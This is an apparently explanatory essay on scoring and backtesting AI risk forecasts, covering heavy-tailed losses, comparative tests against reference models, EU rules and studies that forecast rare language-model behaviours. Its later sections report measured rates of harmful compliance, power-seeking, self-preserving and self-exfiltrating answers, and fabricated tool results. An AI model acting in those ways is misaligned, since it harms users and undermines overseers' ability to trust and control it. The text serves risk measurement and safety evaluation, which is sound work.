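The problem is worse when an evaluator doesn't know how large a loss can get. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, recall a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage. If the evaluator knows only that a distribution has a finite mean, a one-sided test of the mean that raises false alarms at most 5% of the time will also catch a wrong mean at most 5% of the time, however many outcomes it uses.

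The reason is that a tiny probability of an enormous loss can change the mean even if no such loss appears in the data. If the company had an additional 1-in-10,000 chance each quarter of losing $10 billion, its expected quarterly loss would nearly double, from $1.08 million to $2.08 million, but the chance of that loss occurring within 20 quarters would be 0.2%.

Losses can't fall below zero, however, and this makes half of the problem solvable. Large losses can prove that a reported mean is too low, although small losses can never prove that it is high enough. The test resembles the betting method for expected shortfall. A gambler who stakes a constant share t of their wealth against a reported mean r ends up with

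M(t) = Π (1 − t + t yᵢ/r)

where yᵢ is the loss in quarter i. If the true mean is r or less, the bets don't make money on average. Zhu and Duchi proved that the evaluator may look at the whole record, pick the share that would have earned the most, and treat 1/M as a valid p-value. Wang and Zhao had conjectured this in 2003. The number of quarters must be fixed in advance, so the evaluator gives up the freedom to stop early that e-backtesting allows.

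Suppose 20 quarters contain one disaster, one $1 million loss and 18 quarters without a loss. Against the reported mean of 0.08, the gambler's best share is 7.4%, which multiplies the initial wealth by 21.9. The p-value is 0.046, so the test rejects the report at the 5% level. For the true mean of 1.08, the p-value is 0.73. If the disaster had been another $1 million loss, the p-value for the report would have been 0.95. The evaluator therefore has to wait for a disaster to expose the careless company, but in this example one is enough.

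### Losses with an infinite mean

For some kinds of loss, the best-fitting models have no finite mean. Many of these models follow a power law, in which the probability of a loss above x shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/x^α for large x. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if α is below 2, and the mean is infinite if α is below 1.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates of the tail index. The estimates are 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from both cyber risks and nuclear power accidents. For banks' operational losses, which include fraud and system failures, estimates from Basel Committee data range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines, and six are below 1. Nobody has comparable data on AI incidents, but cyberattacks are among the harms that developers are trying to forecast.

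If losses have an infinite mean, forecasts of that mean can't be scored, because there is no finite true value to forecast. The average loss never converges as data accumulates. With a tail index of 0.65, a record 100 times as long typically has an average about 12 times as high, because a few huge losses dominate the total. Expected shortfall is also infinite at every level.

No loss can be unlimited, because the world contains a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang accept this but warn that capping the model can give unstable or misleading results. The instability can be shown with a calculation that assumes every incident costs at least $1 million and losses follow an exact power law with an index of 0.65.

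| Largest loss counted | Expected loss per incident |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $30 million |
| $100 billion | $159 million |
| $1 trillion | $358 million |

Only about 1% of incidents in this model cause losses above $1 billion, but the expected loss depends mainly on how much of those losses the forecaster counts. Two developers with identical beliefs about ordinary incidents could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of twelve.

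A regulator can avoid the problem by choosing the cap itself. It could ask for "the expected loss per quarter, counting no quarter as more than $1 billion." This quantity has a finite true value for any distribution, and squared error is strictly consistent for it. The regulator can then ask separately for the probability that a quarter's loss exceeds $1 billion. Quantiles are also usable. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the ranking of losses over methods based on averages whenever an infinite mean is possible.

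Heavy tails also make comparisons between forecasters unreliable, even when the mean is finite. The standard tool is the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) shows that this method fails when the score differences have infinite variance. A test designed to have a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference between equally good forecasters may have a 70% chance, and a larger sample doesn't help. If the mean of the differences doesn't exist either, the test can fail to detect the problem however long the record is.

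Squared errors have half the tail index of the forecast errors themselves, so forecast errors with an index of 3 and finite variance produce squared errors with an index of 1.5 and infinite variance. The pinball loss has the same index as the forecast errors.

Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling, in which the evaluator recomputes the test statistic on many shorter stretches of the record and uses the spread of those values, instead of the normal distribution, to decide what counts as a large difference. They tested this on risk forecasts for exchange rates in emerging markets. The standard test suggested that one elaborate model beat all nine of its competitors. With subsampling, they could no longer rule out that simple forecasts based on a rolling window of past data were just as good.

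### Why no score can elicit the worst case

Brehmer and Strokorb proved that neither the worst possible loss nor the tail index is elicitable, though some people would rather ask a developer for one of these.

The worst possible loss and the tail index both belong to a family called max-functionals. The value of a max-functional for a mixture of two distributions is the larger of its values for the two parts. Suppose the worst possible loss is $10 million if a safeguard works and $1 billion if it fails. If the safeguard has any chance of failing, the worst possible loss is $1 billion. The tail index follows the reverse rule, and the same proof covers it. A mixture takes the smaller of the two indices, because a smaller index means a heavier tail and the mixture has the heavier of the two tails.

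Max-functionals have convex level sets, so the usual mixture argument doesn't rule them out. Brehmer and Strokorb use a different one. If some score were strictly consistent for the worst possible loss, a report of $10 million would have a lower expected penalty than a report of $1 billion when the safeguard is certain to work, and a higher one when it is certain to fail. The difference between the two expected penalties changes linearly with the probability of failure, so the reports must tie at some probability between 0 and 1. But no such score can exist, because the worst possible loss at that probability is still $1 billion, and the $1 billion report should therefore have a strictly lower expected penalty.

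Variance and expected shortfall can be scored if forecasters report additional numbers, but this doesn't work for the worst possible loss. Max-functionals have infinite elicitation complexity under the mild conditions that each reported number is elicitable on its own and changes continuously as distributions mix. Any formula that computed the worst possible loss from a finite list of such numbers would have to give the same answer everywhere, except perhaps at the edge of their range.

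Even when a forecaster reports the whole distribution, scoring it may not reveal a serious error in the tail. Suppose a company's losses never exceed $50 million, and a forecaster reports the correct distribution with one change, a one-in-a-billion chance that the loss follows a power law with an infinite mean. The forecast now has an unlimited worst case and an infinite expected loss. Its expected log score is worse by at most about a billionth of a nat, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the correct distribution would take at least 3 billion outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, under every proper scoring rule, a forecast can get the tail completely wrong and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

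They point out that people seldom need the tail index itself and mostly use it to extrapolate from moderately large losses to a high quantile or an expected shortfall. An evaluator can score a quantile on its own and an expected shortfall together with a quantile. A regulator should therefore ask for the 99.9% quantile and let the developer choose a tail index when calculating it. A stated maximum is still worth publishing because a single larger loss would refute it, although smaller losses can never confirm it.

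### Judging forecasters only after disasters

People tend to ask who predicted a disaster only after it has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

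Selecting the cases this way rewards alarmists. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported the correct mean each time. Another knew only the overall average. An "extremist" added 2.5 to the correct mean, when the standard deviation of the outcomes was 1.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
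|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Knows only the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scored about ten times worse than the informed forecaster across all outcomes, but better on the highest ones. This reversal is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When the predictable part of the outcome was large enough, the informed forecaster scored better even on the highest outcomes.

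As with squared error weighted by the loss, a weight that depends on the outcome changes the best report. If a regulator scores the probability of a disaster only in quarters when one occurs, the best report is 100%, whatever the true probability. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that an alarmist risks nothing under this rule, since nobody evaluates the forecast until a disaster happens. It also shows that even grouping forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation. A regulator can avoid this bias by grouping them by forecast instead, for instance by reviewing every model that developers rated as high-risk, whether or not an incident followed.

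An evaluator who cares most about large losses can use a threshold-weighted score. The ordinary version, the continuous ranked probability score, takes the forecast probability of a loss at or below z, computes its Brier score, and adds up the results over all values of z. The weighted version multiplies each Brier score by a weight w(z):

S(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a loss of at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual loss was at most z and 0 otherwise. If the weight w is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the score depends only on the forecast for losses above the threshold. Every quarter is still scored, including those without a disaster, because they are also evidence about the probability of one.

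The table applies this to the running example with a threshold of $10 million. Each forecaster gives a probability for the $50 million loss. The true probability is 2%.

| Forecast probability | Penalty without a disaster | Penalty in a disaster | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 0.800 |
| 2% (true) | 0.016 | 38.4 | 0.784 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 25.6 | 2.080 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 39.2 |

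A regulator who judged forecasts only on the quarters when disasters happened would choose the forecaster who predicts one every quarter. A threshold-weighted score avoids this because its expected penalty is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, it also ranked the informed forecaster ahead of the extremist again, with penalties of 0.018 and 0.575. Lerch and colleagues know of no similar fix for forecasts that consist of a single number, so a developer would have to publish a distribution, or at least probabilities for several levels of loss.

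Threshold weighting removes the reward for alarmism, but it can't make up for a lack of disasters in the record. The weighted score is built from Brier scores, so it too barely separates a forecast of 2% from one of 0%. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighting can waste information. They compared a correct normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, and set the length of the record so that about five outcomes fell in the tail region. For thresholds far out in the tail, tests using the unweighted log score identified the wrong forecast much more often than tests using the weighted scores. Their power was close to that of the likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test possible when one of the two forecasts is exactly right.

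### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Researchers can get around the shortage of outcomes by forecasting a model's outputs instead of the harm that follows from them. Outputs take only computing time to generate, and a developer can produce thousands in an afternoon.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict from a small test how a model would behave over many more queries. A test that runs each query once and finds no bad output reveals very little, so they measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. This chance is often tiny but not zero, even for a query the model nearly always refuses.

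The method estimates how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, an assumption they motivate with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 10⁻¹², and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁸. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 12 to 8. If it keeps falling by a third with each factor of ten, one query in 10,000 exceeds 10⁻⁵·³, and one in 100,000 exceeds 10⁻³·⁶, or about 1 in 3,600.

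The main experiment used small test sets of queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in much larger held-out sets. The queries, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, were all designed to extract instructions. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The comparison method fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the riskiest ten.

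| Highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, predicted from 100 to 1,000 | Riskiest ten queries | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer who relied on one such forecast would usually be within a factor of ten of the truth but occasionally off by far more.

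They also tested how often a system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answers to multiple-choice questions. They made forecasts only where no prompt in the test set had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. Their forecasts of how often prompts would cross that threshold were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the log-normal curve.

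These forecasts can be scored because the held-out queries came from the same source as the test queries. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt to the model. The held-out sets were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, while a popular model receives billions of queries. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of *any* harmful answer would have taken too many samples.

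*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce the sampling required. It first shows that testing a single answer per request can understate the risk. Given 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% when it produced only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

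Their method is importance sampling. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, so that it refuses less often. They sample answers from the unsafe version, and a second AI model judges which are harmful. Each harmful answer then gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampling model:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

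Here k is the number of answers, p and q are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and the sampling model, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the sampling model are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated risk is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. If we sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. In the paper's experiments, importance sampling matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

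The estimates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst rewording. A risk figure for a single phrasing is therefore close to useless for forecasting what users will encounter.

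The estimates become more useful when they cover many phrasings. The researchers split the 7,725 rewritten requests at random and used 30% to predict the other 70%. If a share G of the 30% has a risk of at most τ, the predicted chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − Gⁿ. The predictions agreed well with the results for the other 70% across a range of thresholds.

This test is easier than it sounds because a random split puts about seven or eight rewordings of each request in the prediction group. The "unseen" requests are therefore mostly paraphrases of seen ones. Holding out all 25 versions of a request together would have been a harder test. The formula also predicts a chance of zero for any threshold above the riskiest request in the prediction group, because G is 1 there. The curve that Jones and colleagues fit can extend further, but it requires an assumption about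 the tail.

The same judge also grades the answers to both groups of requests. If it misses a kind of harmful answer, the predictions and the held-out results will agree with each other but both be too low. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason before responding. They suggest extending it to reasoning models and to longer conversations, which would require a simulated user.

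## Comparing a developer with a reference model

A comparative test checks whether one forecaster's estimates have scored better than another's on the same outcomes. For AI risk, the two forecasters would be a developer and a reference model, the standard forecast a regulator would otherwise rely on. The comparison is needed because a calibration test can show that a developer's estimates are wrong, but not whether the regulator has better ones.

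### The test statistic and the three zones

Both forecasters have to state the same functional for the same outcomes before those outcomes occur. The evaluator then applies a scoring function that is strictly consistent for that functional, and computes a difference for each period t:

dₜ = S(developer's report, yₜ) − S(reference model's report, yₜ)

A positive difference means that the developer did worse in that period. To allow for luck, the Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference by its standard error:

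T = d̄ / (σ̂/√n)

Here σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of periods. If the two forecasters are equally good and n is large, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it is above 1.645 about 5% of the time and below −1.645 equally often.

Fissler and colleagues use T to test both the hypothesis that the developer's estimates are at least as good as the reference model's and the hypothesis that they are no better.

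| T | Zone | What the evaluator can reject at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| −1.645 or lower | Green | The developer is at most as good as the reference |
| Between −1.645 and 1.645 | Yellow | Neither hypothesis |
| 1.645 or higher | Red | The developer is at least as good as the reference |

The colours come from the Basel rules, but the zones work differently. Nolde and Ziegel explain that the Basel zones reflect increasing confidence that a bank's model is wrong. The comparative test uses the same level of confidence on both sides, and its yellow zone contains the records that don't show which forecaster is better.

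### Nine incidents in 200 weeks

Suppose a developer estimates a 2% probability of a defined incident every week, and the reference model estimates 6%. Incidents occur in nine of 200 weeks. The table gives the log scores.

| | Developer (2%) | Reference (6%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each week with an incident | 3.912 | 2.813 | 1.099 |
| Each week without one | 0.020 | 0.062 | −0.042 |
| Total for 200 weeks | 39.07 | 37.14 | 1.93 |

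The reference model has the better total, by an average of 1.93/200 = 0.0096 a week. The weekly differences have a standard deviation of 0.236, so the standard error is 0.236/√200 = 0.0167 and T is about 0.58. This is in the yellow zone, so the comparison is undecided.

A calibration test gives a clearer result, rejecting the developer's figure of 2% at the 5% level. If the true probability were 2%, the expected number of incidents would be four, and the chance of nine or more would be about 2%. The test does not reject the reference model's figure of 6%, which gives an expected 12 incidents and a 23% chance of nine or fewer.

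Both verdicts on the developer are right because the two tests check different things. The calibration test checks whether the true rate could be 2%, the developer's figure. The comparative test uses the log score to check which of the two figures is closer to the truth. The developer's figure has the better expected log score if the true rate is below 3.65%, and the reference model's figure does if the rate is above that. Nine incidents in 200 weeks are compatible with true rates from about 2.1% to 8.4%, at 95% confidence. That range excludes 2% but includes rates on both sides of 3.65%.

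Settling the comparison could take decades. If the true rate is 4.5%, the rate observed so far, the reference model's expected lead reaches 1.645 standard errors after about 1,630 weeks, or 31 years. A forecast of 4.5% would have beaten both the developer and the reference model with a total score of 36.70, but nobody could have known to make it in advance.

The example also shows a weakness of T when incidents are rare. With these two forecasts, the developer is in the green zone if there are at most four incidents and in the red zone if there are at least 14. If the true rate is 3.65%, which makes the forecasters equally good, the chance of green is about 14% and the chance of red is 1.6%, although both should be 5%. The test favours the lower forecast because a record with few incidents also has a small estimated standard error. With no incidents, the standard error is zero and T is undefined.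 In this example, an evaluator can fix this by using exact binomial probabilities, which move the limits to at most two incidents for green and at least 13 for red.

### The burden of proof

In the yellow zone, the result depends on the regulator's starting hypothesis. If the regulator presumes that the developer is at least as good as the reference model, it accepts the developer's figure unless the record is in the red zone. If it presumes that the developer is at most as good, it uses the reference figure unless the record is in the green zone. With T at 0.58, the developer would pass under the first presumption and fail under the second.

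Fissler and colleagues say that switching from one test to the other reverses the onus of proof. They compare this to drug approval, which depends on comparative clinical trials. A trial designed to show that a new drug is superior gives more convincing evidence than one designed to show that it is no worse, because a badly run trial tends to hide differences between treatments. Vague incident definitions and patchy monitoring could similarly make two risk forecasts look equally good.

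The choice matters most when a developer gains from publishing low figures. The table shows how often each zone would occur in the 200-week example, with limits of 4 and 14 incidents.

| True weekly rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (developer is right) | 62.9% | 37.1% | under 0.1% |
| 3.65% (equally good) | 14.2% | 84.2% | 1.6% |
| 6% (reference is right) | 0.6% | 67.9% | 31.5% |

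Suppose the true rate is 6% and the developer knows it but publishes 2%. If the regulator has to prove that the developer's figure is worse, the developer has a 68% chance of keeping its figure. If the developer has to prove that its figure is better, that chance falls to 0.6%.

Smaller understatements are even harder to detect. If a developer reports 5% when the true probability is 6%, its expected disadvantage takes about 5,800 weeks, or 110 years, to reach 1.645 standard errors. A regulator who bears the burden of proof will therefore almost never catch a developer that copies the reference figure and lowers it slightly.

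Reversing the burden of proof puts truthful developers at a disadvantage. A developer whose true rate is 2% would fail to prove it 37% of the time, and would then have to plan for a risk three times as high. It may end up paying for safeguards it doesn't need, but wrongly accepting a developer's 2% figure would expose the public to three times the stated risk. For serious harms, it seems better to make the developer prove its case. A developer that agrees with the reference model can never prove that its own estimate is better, but it loses nothing, since the regulator would use the same figure either way.

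### Wrong models with the right number of exceptions

Nolde and Ziegel simulated daily losses to show how much calibration alone can mislead. Volatility changed from day to day, and the shocks followed a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. Nine methods estimated the risk from the previous 500 days. Each paired one of three assumptions about the shocks (normal, Student's t or skewed t) with one of three ways of estimating the tail. A tenth method used the true process. The table shows some of the results for 5,000 forecasts of the 99% quantile.

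| Forecaster | Days with a loss above the quantile | Average pinball loss (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true process | 0.9% | 1.661 |
| Skewed t, extreme-value tail | 0.9% | 1.693 |
| Student's t, extreme-value tail | 1.0% | 1.706 |
| Normal, extreme-value tail | 1.0% | 1.712 |
| Normal throughout | 2.5% | 1.865 |

Two methods with the wrong distribution almost exactly matched the expected 1%, while the forecaster who knew the true process missed it slightly. In the simplest calibration test, the normal method with an extreme-value tail had a p-value of 1.000, compared with 0.364 for the true process. The scores ranked the forecasters correctly. In the comparative test with the pinball loss, the forecaster who knew the process was in the green zone against every rival and the fully normal method was in the red zone against every rival.

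In a second simulation, Nolde and Ziegel compared a "magician", who knew each day's volatility, with "historians", who used only past losses. Over 5,000 days, losses exceeded the magician's 99% quantile on 1.08% of days and exceeded one historian's on 0.96%. A bank that chose its method by the number of these exceptions would pick the historian. The magician had the better pinball loss, at 0.0275 against the historian's 0.0302.

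Comparing forecasters by their scores also requires a long record. When Nolde and Ziegel cut the evaluation period to 250 days, about one year of trading, and repeated the first simulation 1,000 times, the forecaster that knew the true process beat most of its rivals on the 99% quantile only about 70% of the time. In one unusually calm record, it came last of the ten, while the method that used a normal distribution throughout came first. They found that rankings were reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 outcomes.

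They also applied six of the methods to the NASDAQ Composite share index from 1971 to 2016, which gave 10,920 daily forecasts. For the 99% quantile, only the two methods with extreme-value tails passed the simplest calibration test, with exceptions on 1.1% and 1.2% of days. These two methods also had the best scores. The method that used normal distributions throughout had exceptions on 2.3% of days and was in the red zone when compared with each of the others.

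The results for the quantile and the expected shortfall together were less clear. The normal method with an extreme-value tail failed the stricter calibration test, with a p-value of 0.015, yet it had the best score under one joint scoring function and the second best under another. Nolde and Ziegel call this puzzling but consistent with the theory. As in the 200-week example, a forecast can be shown to be wrong even when no available alternative can be shown to be better.

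They recommend running a calibration test first and comparing only models that pass it with the reference model. In the 200-week example, the developer would fail the calibration test, so the regulator would never make the comparison. A regulator that follows this procedure should also run the calibration test on the reference model, or it might replace a wrong figure with an even less accurate one.

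### Choosing the reference model

The simplest reference is the rate observed in the previous period. In the example, the 6% could come from 12 incidents in the preceding 200 weeks. Anyone can check this figure, and a developer can beat it only by knowing what has changed since. This reference works badly when the previous period had no incidents, because a forecast of 0% gets an infinite log score if an incident occurs, so the developer wins with any forecast above 0%. Adding two imaginary weeks, one with an incident and one without, avoids this by giving a reference of 1/202, or about 0.5%.

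A regulator could instead build its own model, perhaps from the number of users, results on public capability tests and incidents at other companies. Nolde and Ziegel suggest choosing a flexible method known to work well in many circumstances. They also point out that the standardised approaches banks fall back on cannot serve as a reference, because these approaches don't forecast a risk measure. A standard checklist of AI safeguards would be unsuitable for the same reason.

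An expert panel can consider developments that no past data cover, such as a new kind of attack, but panels are slow and expensive. The experts should submit their figures before they see the developer's. If they move towards the developer's figure, the scores differ less and the test can no longer distinguish the two forecasts.

OpenAI's researchers used baselines when they tested forecasts of misbehaviour rates. The regulator has to choose the reference model before the outcomes are known, because someone who picks from several afterwards can usually find one that beats the developer.

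A developer can beat a weak reference model while understating the risk. Suppose the true rate is 4%, the reference model says 10%, and the developer knows the true rate but publishes 2%. The developer still has the better expected log score, so with enough data it reaches the green zone despite reporting half the true risk. Publishing 4% would have earned a better score but the same zone. A regulator can reduce this problem by using a stronger reference model or by basing rewards on the size of the score difference.

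### Unequal information

Comparative tests are useful when the reference model has information that the developer lacks or ignores. Fissler and colleagues ran these tests on two simulated forecasters, only one of whom knew each day's average return. When the company was the better-informed forecaster, it landed in the green zone in 88% of 10,000 runs of 250 days for the 99% quantile, and in 87% for the quantile and expected shortfall together. Swapping the roles reverses the sign of T, so a company that ignored the daily information would land in the red zone about as often, even though it would usually pass a calibration test.

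Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, describe a result by Holzmann and Eulert. If two forecasters make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, the better-informed forecaster's expected score is at least as good under every consistent scoring function.

In AI, neither forecaster is likely to know everything the other knows. A developer has seen its unreleased test results, while a government panel may have seen classified reports about attackers. In that case, Holzmann and Eulert's result doesn't apply, and which forecaster is better may depend on which score is used.

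### Incidents that come in clusters

The standard error formula in the 200-week example assumes that the weekly score differences are independent. If one newly discovered jailbreak causes incidents for several weeks in a row, the formula gives a standard error that is too small.

The usual remedy is a standard error that allows for autocorrelation, meaning correlation between one period and the next. Suppose the correlation between the differences in adjacent weeks is 0.3, and it fades geometrically for weeks further apart. The true standard error is then about 1.36 times the ordinary one. For a record with 14 incidents, this correction lowers T from 1.85 to 1.36, which moves the record from the red zone to the yellow zone. But with so few incidents, the evaluator can estimate the correlation only roughly.

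Nolde and Ziegel take the conditions under which this correction works from Giacomini and White's *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006). Giacomini and White designed their tests for forecasts from models that may be wrong. *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall* (2024) uses the same kind of standard error to sort forecasts into the three zones.

The correction still applies if the developer changes models during the record. A developer would probably replace its model several times in 200 weeks, which is nearly four years. The test would then assess how well the developer forecasts risk in general, rather than how accurate its figure is for any single model.

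### Rankings that change with the score

Two strictly consistent scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently, as squared error and QLIKE did for expected losses. In the example, the 2% and 6% forecasts tie under the log score when the true rate is 3.65%, and under the Brier score when it is 4%. Between these rates, the developer has the better expected Brier score and the reference model has the better expected log score. If 1,000 weeks contained 38 incidents, the totals would be as follows.

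| Score | Developer (2%) | Reference (6%) | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 36.88 | 37.04 | Developer |
| Log score | 168.09 | 166.43 | Reference |

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, worked out when consistent scores can rank two forecasters differently. All consistent scores give the same ranking on average if one forecaster has all the information the other has, both use correctly specified models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score. Real forecasters rarely meet all three, so Patton regards disagreement between scores as the norm.

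He found an example in forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, Federal Reserve staff beat a survey of professional forecasters, which beat a survey of consumers. The rankings switched under other scores that are also consistent for the mean but penalise errors in one direction more heavily than in the other.

Gneiting advised announcing either the scoring function or the functional. Patton argues that announcing the functional is generally not enough, and that forecasters should know the exact score beforehand. If a forecaster's model is imperfect, its best version may depend on which errors do the most harm. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* adds that an evaluator who chooses the score after seeing the data could manipulate the ranking. If the harm from wrong forecasts is known, the score should reflect it.

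The disagreement has at least one exception. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) considers forecasts of shares that add up to one, such as the shares of incidents from different causes. For one definition of the average share, based on the Fisher–Rao distance, every consistent score gives the same ranking.

Ehm and colleagues developed a way to see how much a ranking of forecasts depends on the score. They proved that every regular consistent score for an event probability is a weighted average of simple scores, each of which corresponds to a decision. For example, suppose an incident costs $1 million, and a developer can prevent it by paying for a week of extra protection. The developer pays whenever the forecast probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by $1 million. The table shows the total cost of following each forecast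 over the 200 weeks with nine incidents.

| Cost of one week's protection | Following the 2% forecast | Following the 6% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| $30,000 | $9 million | $6 million |
| $50,000 | $9 million | $10 million |
| $70,000 | $9 million | $9 million |

The forecasts lead to different decisions only if protection costs between $20,000 and $60,000 a week. Within that range, the 6% forecast leads to better decisions if protection costs less than $45,000, and the 2% forecast does if it costs more. A decision's simple score is its total cost minus what someone with perfect foresight would have paid. A Murphy diagram plots these scores for both forecasts against the cost of protection.

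The Brier score weights all ratios of protection cost to incident cost equally. The log score gives a ratio θ the weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is large when protection costs much less than the incident. The log score therefore starts to favour the 6% forecast at a lower true rate than the Brier score does. This weighting also makes the log score the more natural choice for catastrophic incidents with cheap precautions.

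If one forecast's curve in a Murphy diagram is never above the other's, its average score is at least as good under every consistent scoring function. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance when it holds for expected scores. In the example, the reference model's curve would never have been above the developer's with 12 or more incidents, because the observed rate would have been at least 6% and neither forecast would have been too high.

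*Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) develops a statistical test of whether one forecast dominates another. Nolde and Ziegel doubt that regulators could rely on dominance, because it almost never occurred in the data that Ehm and colleagues examined. A regulator will usually have to choose one score and accept that another reasonable score might have favored a different forecast. Publishing the Murphy diagram as well would show readers which decisions the result holds for.

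### What AI rules require

No AI rule appears to require developers to compare the accuracy of their risk forecasts with that of a reference model's once outcomes are known. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the Act vague about how to do this. The EU's Code of Practice adds many details and mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, but does not prescribe a test of that accuracy.

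The Code lets a signatory avoid some duties by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies. According to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends on benchmark results and on characteristics such as the models' architecture. This comparison of two AI systems before any harm has occurred is easy to confuse with a comparative test, which compares two forecasts after the outcomes are known.

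Some parts of the Code would make a comparative test easier to introduce. The Future of Life Institute notes that signatories must report serious incidents, keep those reports for at least five years and keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten. A record of 200 weeks would fit within both periods. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, so signatories might face pressure to use comparative tests if these became standard practice in AI risk forecasting. Before anyone could run such a test, the AI Office would have to define an event that all signatories forecast, obtain a reference forecast for it and announce the score.

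## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates

OpenAI's researchers tested their own forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the company released in March 2026. They defined 20 kinds of misbehaviour, forecast how often each would occur in ChatGPT, and chose a score and two reference forecasts before looking at the outcomes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the forecasts correctly predicted most of the large changes in these rates, but did no better on the preregistered score than assuming that nothing would change.

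### Replaying old conversations

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. They drew random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the previous model, and kept each conversation up to that message. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour that might need their own category. An older model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for each category of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the release, the same grader with the same instructions measured the rates in real GPT-5.4 conversations.

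Eleven of the categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as making up a tool's results. For these nine, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

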